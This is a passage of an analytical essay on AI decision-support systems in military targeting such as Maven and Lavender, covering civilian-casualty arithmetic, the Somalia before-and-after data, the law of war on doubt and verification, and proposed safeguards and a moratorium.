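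When the hypothetical army lowered its confidence threshold, its precision fell from 91% to 69%. That drop raises *m*, the share of strikes that hit a misidentified person, from 0.09 to 0.31, so 1,000 strikes kill 220 more misidentified people. If looser orders raise *k*, the number of bystanders killed per strike, from 1 to 5, the same 1,000 strikes kill 4,000 more bystanders, about 18 times the increase caused by the lower threshold.

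When targets are isolated, however, the loss of precision does more harm than looser orders. On empty roads, looser orders might raise *k* only from 0.02 to 0.1, which adds 80 deaths per 1,000 strikes. The two changes cause the same number of deaths when *k* rises by 0.22, or about one more bystander killed in every four or five strikes. The argument that orders matter most is therefore strongest for attacks on family homes and weakest for attacks on lone men in the countryside.

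A lower threshold produces a longer list of flagged people, and comparing equal numbers of strikes leaves out that effect. The table shows how many civilians would die if the invented army attacked everyone it flagged.

| | 1 bystander killed per strike | 5 bystanders killed per strike |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold, 10,960 strikes | 11,920 | 55,760 |
| Lower threshold, 23,200 strikes | 30,400 | 123,200 |

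If each strike kills one bystander, lowering the threshold adds 18,480 deaths. About two-thirds of those are bystanders killed in the extra strikes, many of which hit real fighters. An audit limited to misidentified people would miss these bystanders.

Raising the number of bystanders accepted per strike, with the threshold unchanged, adds 43,840 deaths. Making both changes adds 111,280, which is 48,960 more than the two separate increases combined. These extra deaths occur only because the army both lengthened the list and accepted more bystanders per strike. Any way of dividing them between the software's settings and the orders is arbitrary, which is one reason the dispute over Gaza is so hard to settle.

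The formula fits buildings less well, because a mistake about a building can kill everyone inside. The roughly 157 deaths at the Minab school are about as many as a 16-point fall in precision would add over 1,000 strikes on lone individuals. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) covers two strikes in Yemen in 2025 that killed an average of more than 70 civilians each. A handful of such strikes can account for most of a campaign's deaths, and the average is then a poor guide to the effect of a change in software or orders.

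### Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars records to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises his counts, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

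| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher rate for the other 19. The split depends on the order of the calculation, but the number of strikes accounts for most of the increase either way. If the higher rate is applied first, to the original 64 strikes, it accounts for only eight of the extra deaths, and the added strikes account for 46.

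If about nine of the first 64 strikes and 31 of the next 153 harmed civilians, the share of strikes that did so rose from about 14% to 20%. The typical harmful strike does not seem to have become deadlier, since on these counts harmful strikes killed an average of between two and three people in both periods. More misidentified targets could explain the rise, but so could a weaker requirement to make sure that no civilians were present.

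The rise in the share of harmful strikes may also be due to chance. If the true risk had stayed the same, a difference this large would still appear about one time in four. The comparison of death rates is even less reliable, because a single strike could reverse it. *Somali Civilian Deaths Intensify Scrutiny of US Operations*, a summary of an investigation by the Guardian, reports that an American drone strike on the town of Jamaame in November 2025 killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children. One additional strike with that death toll before December 2017 would have raised the earlier rate to 0.57 deaths per strike, above the later rate.

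Even a reliable increase in civilian harm would not show how much AI contributed, because other things also changed in 2017. In March, about nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which freed commanders from the "near certainty" standard. His administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm per strike.

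Maven may have increased the number of strikes, since it was meant to find more targets faster. It may also have made each strike safer than it would otherwise have been. If the new rules alone would have pushed the rate to 0.7 deaths per strike, the actual rate of 0.52 would be an improvement. Shabibi finds no evidence that AI reduced harm, but accepts that firm conclusions about its role are "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

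From March to December 2017, the new rules applied but Maven had not yet arrived. A jump in civilian harm during those months would suggest that the rules contributed, and a further jump in 2018 might be partly due to Maven. A researcher could check this using Airwars' searchable database, which covers every known US action in Somalia since 2007, according to The Intercept (2020). Nine months may contain too few strikes for a clear answer, though, and attitudes within the military could still confound the comparison. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

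A separate Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The minimums in Shabibi's comparison add up to 104 in four years. The two counts must use different criteria. Shabibi's may include strikes with a weaker link to US forces.

Official figures are much lower. A document obtained by The Intercept (2019) shows that US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two credible. The document and a former commander's remarks suggest that the command may have classed every man of military age killed in a strike as a combatant. If it did, it would have recorded each misidentified man as a correct target, and *m* would be close to zero however often it misidentified people.

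Nobody can now use official assessments to extend the comparison. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, though it announced at least 104 strikes between January and the end of November 2026.

### What the data from Gaza and Iran can show

In Gaza several causes changed almost together. The army raised its casualty limit on the first day of the war, halved the corroboration it required at about the same time, and approved wide use of Lavender's lists around two weeks later. In principle, daily figures could separate the effect of the orders from that of the lists. If deaths per target jumped on 7 October and then stayed level when the army adopted the lists, the orders would look more important. But in those weeks more than a million people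 also had to leave their homes, the air force used up its pre-war targets, and the ground invasion began, all of which could have affected deaths per target.

Casualty lists are better evidence of bystander deaths than of misidentified targets. Nearly all of the fighters were men, so the deaths of women and children set a minimum for the number of bystanders killed. A man wrongly taken for a militant is harder to identify, because he is listed with the other male dead, who include both fighters and bystanders.

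Suppose that 1,000 strikes kill 1,000 targeted men and 3,000 bystanders, of whom 800 are men. The list of the dead would contain 1,800 men and 2,200 women and children whether 100 or 300 of the targeted men were civilians. Finding the error rate would require establishing who each targeted man was and whether he belonged to an armed group.

Spink suggests that Israel's higher casualty limit increased civilian deaths. The number of very deadly strikes in October 2023 is not enough to establish whether it did, because a lower confidence threshold would also have raised that number by leading the air force to strike more family homes.

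Official statements on Iran give the number of targets and little else. American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets by 9 April 2026, according to Central Command figures on Vision of Humanity, a website on peace and conflict. The deaths at Minab average about one for every 83 of those targets, which makes the worst known error of the campaign look negligible. There is no earlier American campaign of this size against Iran to compare it with, and the public does not know what rules or thresholds applied.

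Journalists and investigators have studied the Minab strike more closely than any other of the war, yet counts of the dead still differ, and Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives only a minimum of 95 for the wounded. Most of the other 13,000 targets have received far less scrutiny.

Even an exact count of civilian deaths would not establish their cause. The Pentagon accepts that its two strikes in Yemen killed more than 140 civilians, but it is impossible to tell from that number alone whether the planners expected those deaths. They may have expected them and judged the target worth it, in which case the orders matter most. They may instead have underestimated the deaths, or attacked the wrong place because the target file was wrong.

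### Records that would separate the causes

The most useful single record is the estimate of civilian deaths made before the strike. Suppose an army raises the number of expected civilian deaths an officer can approve without asking anyone from 5 to 20, and a strike then kills 12 civilians. If the estimate was 12, the officer could approve the strike alone only because the limit had been raised. If the estimate was zero, the officer could have approved it under either limit, and investigators should examine how staff identified the target and counted the people there.

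With such files for a whole campaign, an auditor could make four comparisons.

| Strikes to examine | What they would measure |
|---|---|
| Strikes on candidates who scored between the new threshold and the old one | Deaths that followed from lowering the threshold |
| Strikes with an estimate between the old casualty limit and the new one | Deaths that the higher limit allowed |
| Strikes that killed many more civilians than the estimate | Errors about who was present |
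| Strikes on wrong targets that another database had already contradicted | Failures of review and record-keeping |

Some strikes would appear in more than one row. A candidate may have scored below the old threshold and also had an estimate above the old limit, so either earlier setting would have stopped the attack. The formula could not divide the deaths from these strikes between the causes, but the files would at least show how many there were.

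The auditor would also need to know when settings or orders changed, which software the staff used, and how long each reviewer spent on the file. The auditor would need the files on rejected candidates as well, to tell whether reviewers removed many wrong names or received a good list. Someone independent of the unit that carried out each strike would have to establish who died, because an army that counts every dead man as a fighter will find no errors of identification.

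The best natural experiment would compare units that changed their practices on different dates. If one Israeli unit dropped corroboration in October and another kept it until December, while both used Lavender's scores under the same casualty limit, the difference in wrongly chosen targets would be a fair measure of corroboration's effect. The Israeli military may have enough material to attempt this, because soldiers have described such differences between units.

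The Pentagon's office for operational testing would be a natural place to study how Maven performs with real staff under real time pressure. But a Government Accountability Office report, summarised by Legis1, found that staff cuts and reorganisation had weakened the office's oversight of 173 weapons programmes. Defense Daily reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have asked Hegseth to justify the cuts and explain why he classified the office's weapons reports, which were previously public.

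## How much certainty the law requires and which safeguards follow

An auditor with complete records could work out how often an army struck the wrong people, but would still need a standard for deciding whether that was too often. The law of war sets a standard but doesn't express it as a percentage. People who think a number could satisfy that standard tend to favor regulating confidence thresholds. Those who think the law requires an investigation of each target give priority to corroboration, staff and time.

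### Doubt and verification

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Britain, France and Germany. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. The treaty covers international armed conflicts, so it would not govern American strikes on al-Shabaab in Somalia even if the United States had ratified it.

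Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who is in doubt about whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally have a civilian use, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. If the slightest doubt counted, an army could hardly ever attack an enemy who wore no uniform. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information.

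Article 57 adds the duty to "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is military. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers this duty probably part of customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty and applies in civil wars. In a case like Minab, this duty matters more than the presumption, which applies only when there is doubt. Planners who trusted an old label may have had no doubt about the building, but verification is supposed to make them look for reasons to doubt.

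What is feasible depends on weighing civilian lives against military burdens such as delay, staff time and missed targets. Suppose an extra check would halve a system's errors. If 20% of candidates are wrong, the check spares 20 people in every 200 candidates, but if only 1% are wrong, it spares one. The same delay could be legally required in the first case and optional in the second. Wolf therefore puts measuring the error rate first among the precautions, since an army that has never measured it cannot show that a further check would have spared too few people to justify the burden. In his view, an extremely high error rate that reviewers do not correct may make the whole method indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

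Wolf also argues that the duty applies at every stage, including the choice of software, from deciding which groups are lawful targets to confirming that the man in the house is the one on the list. If analysts working by hand make fewer mistakes, an army may have to use them despite the delay. But he sees no intrinsic reason why software must be less accurate, and by the same logic an army with a more accurate program might have a duty to use it.

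Courts judge commanders by what was reasonable at the time. In the *Galić* case of 2003, about the siege of Sarajevo, judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked whether an attacker in those circumstances, with the information available, could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant. This test protects an officer who made an honest and reasonable mistake, but it gives less protection to the institution behind him. A committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor, which Wolf quotes, wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. If an officer missed a warning because the army had not linked its databases, he might truthfully plead that the warning was unavailable to him, but the army would have a weaker excuse.

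Until 2023 the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 revision instead tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This brings American policy much closer to the Protocol but leaves open how strongly the information must point to a military objective.

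Israel's Supreme Court held in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings that the army needs thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activities before attacking them as a participant in hostilities, and that it must verify carefully in case of doubt. None of these standards sets a numerical threshold for certainty.

### The case for a stated minimum, and the case against

Wolf observes that an attacker can only identify someone as a target with some degree of probability, even when the person wears an enemy uniform. Officers who apply a verbal standard such as "reasonable belief" therefore already accept some risk of error. The phrase might mean 70% to one officer and 95% to another, and neither would have to write the figure down. A stated minimum probability would make them all accept the same risk.

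A numerical minimum for certainty also lets investigators check whether an army hits too many wrong targets. If the minimum is 95%, then 1,000 strikes should hit at most about 50 wrong targets. An inquiry that found 150 would have strong evidence that officers had broken the rule or that their probabilities were wrong. Without a number, the army could defend each of the 150 as an honest mistake, and nobody could easily show that the total was too high.

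The first objection is that a system's raw score is not a probability unless someone has calibrated it. The features behind the score are also usually proxies for a legal reason to attack. Wolf contrasts a man seen carrying ammunition for an armed group with one who shares a WhatsApp group with a militant. Carrying the ammunition is itself a legal reason to attack the first man, whereas being in the chat group only correlates with such a reason. A uniform is also a proxy, but a very reliable one where armies enforce its use.

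Supporters of a minimum can answer that it should apply to all the evidence together, including what analysts find, rather than to the raw score. But then an analyst has to estimate the final figure, and may write 95% because they know it will get the file approved.

A single minimum confidence level also cannot suit every target. A soldier who sees a man aim a rocket launcher at a convoy has seconds to act, and waiting could cost lives. An officer considering a man asleep at home with his family can usually wait, and a mistake would do more harm. An army could set several minimums by type of target and urgency, which would answer much of this objection but make the rule more complicated.

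The most serious worry is that a confidence figure will replace inquiry into the target. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a June briefing for diplomats by Human Rights Watch, warns that civilian protection will gradually weaken if states let probabilistic outputs replace legal assessment. The organisation thinks the law requires qualitative judgements that statistics cannot supply. If this means that probability has no place in the decision, it goes too far, because human judgement can also have a measurable error rate. Even so, a minimum confidence threshold could weaken verification.

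### A candidate scored 90%, with nothing else

Suppose that 100 men each have a score of 90% and that the scores are well calibrated, so 90 of them are fighters. Analysts then search for independent evidence. They find it for 60% of the fighters and, mistakenly, for 10% of the others. (The figures are invented.)

| | Fighters | Others | Chance that a man in this group is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
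| Before any search | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Search finds corroboration | 54 | 1 | 98% |
| Search finds none | 36 | 9 | 80% |

If the law requires at least 85% certainty that a man is a fighter, the army may strike all 100 men as long as nobody searches for corroboration. Once analysts search, 45 of the men fall below the minimum, including nine of the ten who are not fighters. A minimum alone therefore gives an army a reason not to search. Requiring corroboration for every candidate would remove that reason and spare the nine, but it would also spare 36 fighters, a military disadvantage that the law lets a commander weigh.

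"No corroboration" can mean that nobody has checked a man or that analysts checked and found nothing. If an unchecked man's name will stay on a list for weeks, a search is feasible, and striking him without one would breach the duty to verify even if his score were 97%. Human Rights Watch adds that an army that chooses a fast method of targeting cannot use lack of time as an excuse. This is a sound reading of "feasible" for a planned strike on someone from a list, though in some battles the enemy sets the pace.

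The man whom analysts checked now has a one in five chance of being a civilian. That seems substantial, and a reasonable commander with time to spare would keep watching him. The decision could change if he drove at speed towards a checkpoint in a vehicle that seemed to carry explosives, because the man's conduct would be evidence that does not depend on the score.

The American rule leads to a similar result. An officer could argue that a 90% score "indicates" a military objective and so displaces the presumption, but under the manual, officers are also expected to take feasible precautions to verify that the target is a military objective. A minimum score for allowing a strike could be useful as long as officers apply it after these checks, but meeting the minimum cannot establish that anyone made them.

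### What existing rules cover

American policy on autonomy does not fill this gap. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it expressly excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". That description fits Maven when it recommends a target and a person orders the strike. Even for weapons, Human Rights Watch (2023) found it unclear what an appropriate level is and who decides. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, adds that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

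The directive is being revised. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it, but no new version appears to have become public. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI, and it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". It also calls for reliable and controllable systems, rigorous testing, and commanders who remain accountable. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that a hurried revision might shorten testing and limit human judgement.

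Congress may widen the rules. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI used to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change" because it would cover the planning tools used in Iran. The Senate committee's draft is more detailed. It would require records of target-selection data and logic, a repository of failures and near misses, and realistic operational tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But it largely follows a bill about autonomous weapons, so software that merely recommends targets might be subject only to the House's vaguer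 instruction.

Both committees finished their drafts in June. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put safeguards in the bill.

The international instruments are broader in scope but weaker in force. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support. States that endorse it agree to test their systems, train staff to resist automation bias and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. It is not binding, and it sets no error rate, review time or level of certainty. Human Rights Watch considers such commitments too abstract and fears that talk of "responsibility" obscures duties states already have under the law.

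States have discussed autonomous weapons for years in a United Nations group of government experts. Decision support is discussed in a newer, separate track on military AI in general. A General Assembly resolution of December 2025 convened informal exchanges on that broader subject, which took place in Geneva in June 2026. The exchanges gave governments and campaigners a chance to set an agenda but could not create obligations.

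### Safeguards for each cause

If settings drive the results, the obvious safeguard is to require a record, a test and a signature for any change of threshold. The record would also have to cover retraining and changes to the definition of a target, since either can alter what a score of 80 means while the threshold stays at 80. To test a lower threshold, analysts could check 200 of the names it would add. At an hour per name, this would take 25 analysts one working day. If they could establish who the people really were, the estimated precision would be accurate to within about seven percentage points.

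The memorandum of June 2026 already moves partway towards this. It bars companies from materially modifying a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier would therefore need approval to make a material change to a threshold, but the provision does not restrict the military's own staff.

The main objection to these safeguards is delay. Bill Bender, a retired general who was the Air Force's chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but he also worried that restrictions would outlast the weaknesses that justified them. Delay is less of a problem for logging than for approval, because software can record a change without holding it up. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* shows why logging is needed. It reports that the US government, when asked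 about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly killed civilians, said it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would require that AI systems used for force make errors no more often than trained people do. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) explains that most of the other bills give no such benchmark. Her benchmark is clear, but a system could meet it and still cause many more wrongful deaths by proposing more targets. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would have evaluators test systems with a realistic civilian presence and study how operators interact with them, which comes closer to the conditions in which people make mistakes. The Senate committee's draft would require the Pentagon's testing office to do much of this work, in a year when the department has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

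Those who blame the orders want armies to disclose their rules of engagement and civilian casualty limits. Outsiders could then see that a commander had raised the limit from 5 to 20 and hold someone responsible. Armies reply that an enemy who knew the limit was 5 would keep 6 civilians beside every rocket launcher. This is a real danger while the rules are in force, but a weaker argument against publishing them a year later or showing them to a legislative committee immediately. The United States has released its near-certainty policies, some with redactions, so secrecy need not be total. Disclosure alone does not lower a limit, and its effect depends on whether voters, courts or allies object to what they learn.

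If the trouble lies in institutional practice, the remedies are a minimum standard of corroboration, enough time and staff, and usable databases. Corroboration has the strongest basis in law because it turns the duty to verify into something an auditor can check. In the example above, requiring it would spare 36 fighters, some of whom may go on to kill people. An army could allow exceptions for urgent threats, but a unit under pressure might then describe every target as urgent.

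A minimum review time is easier to evade, because an officer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* points out that Congress's bills require human control without specifying how much time, information and independence reviewers need. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a "temporal minimum" for weapons and, before the Pentagon signs a contract, a certificate of the system's known failures.

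Tying the number of strikes to the number of reviewers would be harder to evade. If 40 analysts each work eight hours a day and each file takes an hour, the army can approve at most 320 targets a day. Commanders would object that this limit could be too low against a strong enemy, and in a large war that would be a serious objection. It is weaker for fixed sites, which analysts can check in peacetime and recheck as war approaches.

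Linking databases might have saved the school in Minab. But intelligence agencies keep information apart because a spy or a hacker who gets into a linked system can reach more of it. Links can also copy a mistake from one database into several others, where it looks like independent confirmation, so each entry would need to carry its original source and date.

The last proposal is a compulsory pause after a strike that kills many civilians. A general halt would give the enemy time to regroup, might tempt it to put civilians in danger, and would give officers a reason to undercount the dead. A narrower pause would avoid much of this. Armed forces do something similar when they ground one type of aircraft after an unexplained crash but keep flying the others. After Minab, commanders could have suspended strikes on fixed sites whose files nobody had recently checked, while continuing to attack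 missile launchers they could see. According to one of CNN's sources, officials knew within days that old information was to blame, so they would have known which files to suspect.

These safeguards do not substitute for one another. Corroboration does not protect the neighbours of a correctly identified fighter, and planners cannot apply a casualty limit to people they do not know are there. Logging is the best first step for a regulator who does not yet know which cause dominates, because every diagnosis requires it and it slows targeting only a little. Corroboration should come next for planned strikes, where the law already requires verification and there is usually time for it.

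### The call for a moratorium

Human Rights Watch wants states to go further and stop using any AI system, including generative AI, "as the basis for targeting decisions". Its June 2026 briefing endorses a call for this moratorium from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations. The moratorium would last until states had excluded unreliable or unlawfully gathered data, kept the speed and scale of operations within what users can mentally handle, ensured that life-and-death decisions were not automated in practice, and required systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

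The argument for stopping first is that armies are testing these systems on real people. The law requires attackers to foresee the effects of their methods, and Human Rights Watch contends that they cannot do so with software that nobody has adequately tested. Withdrawing a faulty system later does not undo the deaths it has already contributed to. Opinio Juris adds that developers often optimise language models to keep users engaged, which can encourage targeting officers to defer to the models when they should be critical.

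Military supporters of AI think the existing safeguards are in the right place. Deptula, the retired general, told Task & Purpose that the important distinction is between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain". On this view, a commander who makes the final decision is bound by the same law whatever software the staff use, and a ban would give up tools that can find civilians as well as targets. The White House memorandum also argues that America's competitors are adopting military AI with little regard for human oversight, so only the United States would be restrained.

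The moratorium's scope depends on how "as the basis" is interpreted. If the phrase covers only strikes that rest on a system's output alone, the ban would resemble a strict corroboration rule, and an army could keep using software to decide which files analysts open first. If it covers any candidate that software first proposed, the ban would end most of what Maven and Lavender reportedly do. The conditions for lifting the ban are also uncertain. Engineers cannot fully explain how large neural networks reach their outputs, so a demanding explainability test could make a temporary ban permanent for the most capable systems.

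A moratorium would reduce the supply of targets, so it appeals most to people who think supply drives the killing. It would leave casualty limits and old databases unchanged. Israel raised its limit before it adopted Lavender's lists, and American planners bombed the wrong building in Belgrade without any AI. Enforcement would also depend on records that armies may not keep. A government that cannot determine whether AI contributed to a strike cannot show that it has complied with a ban, so the transparency that Human Rights Watch demands alongside the moratorium would have to come first.
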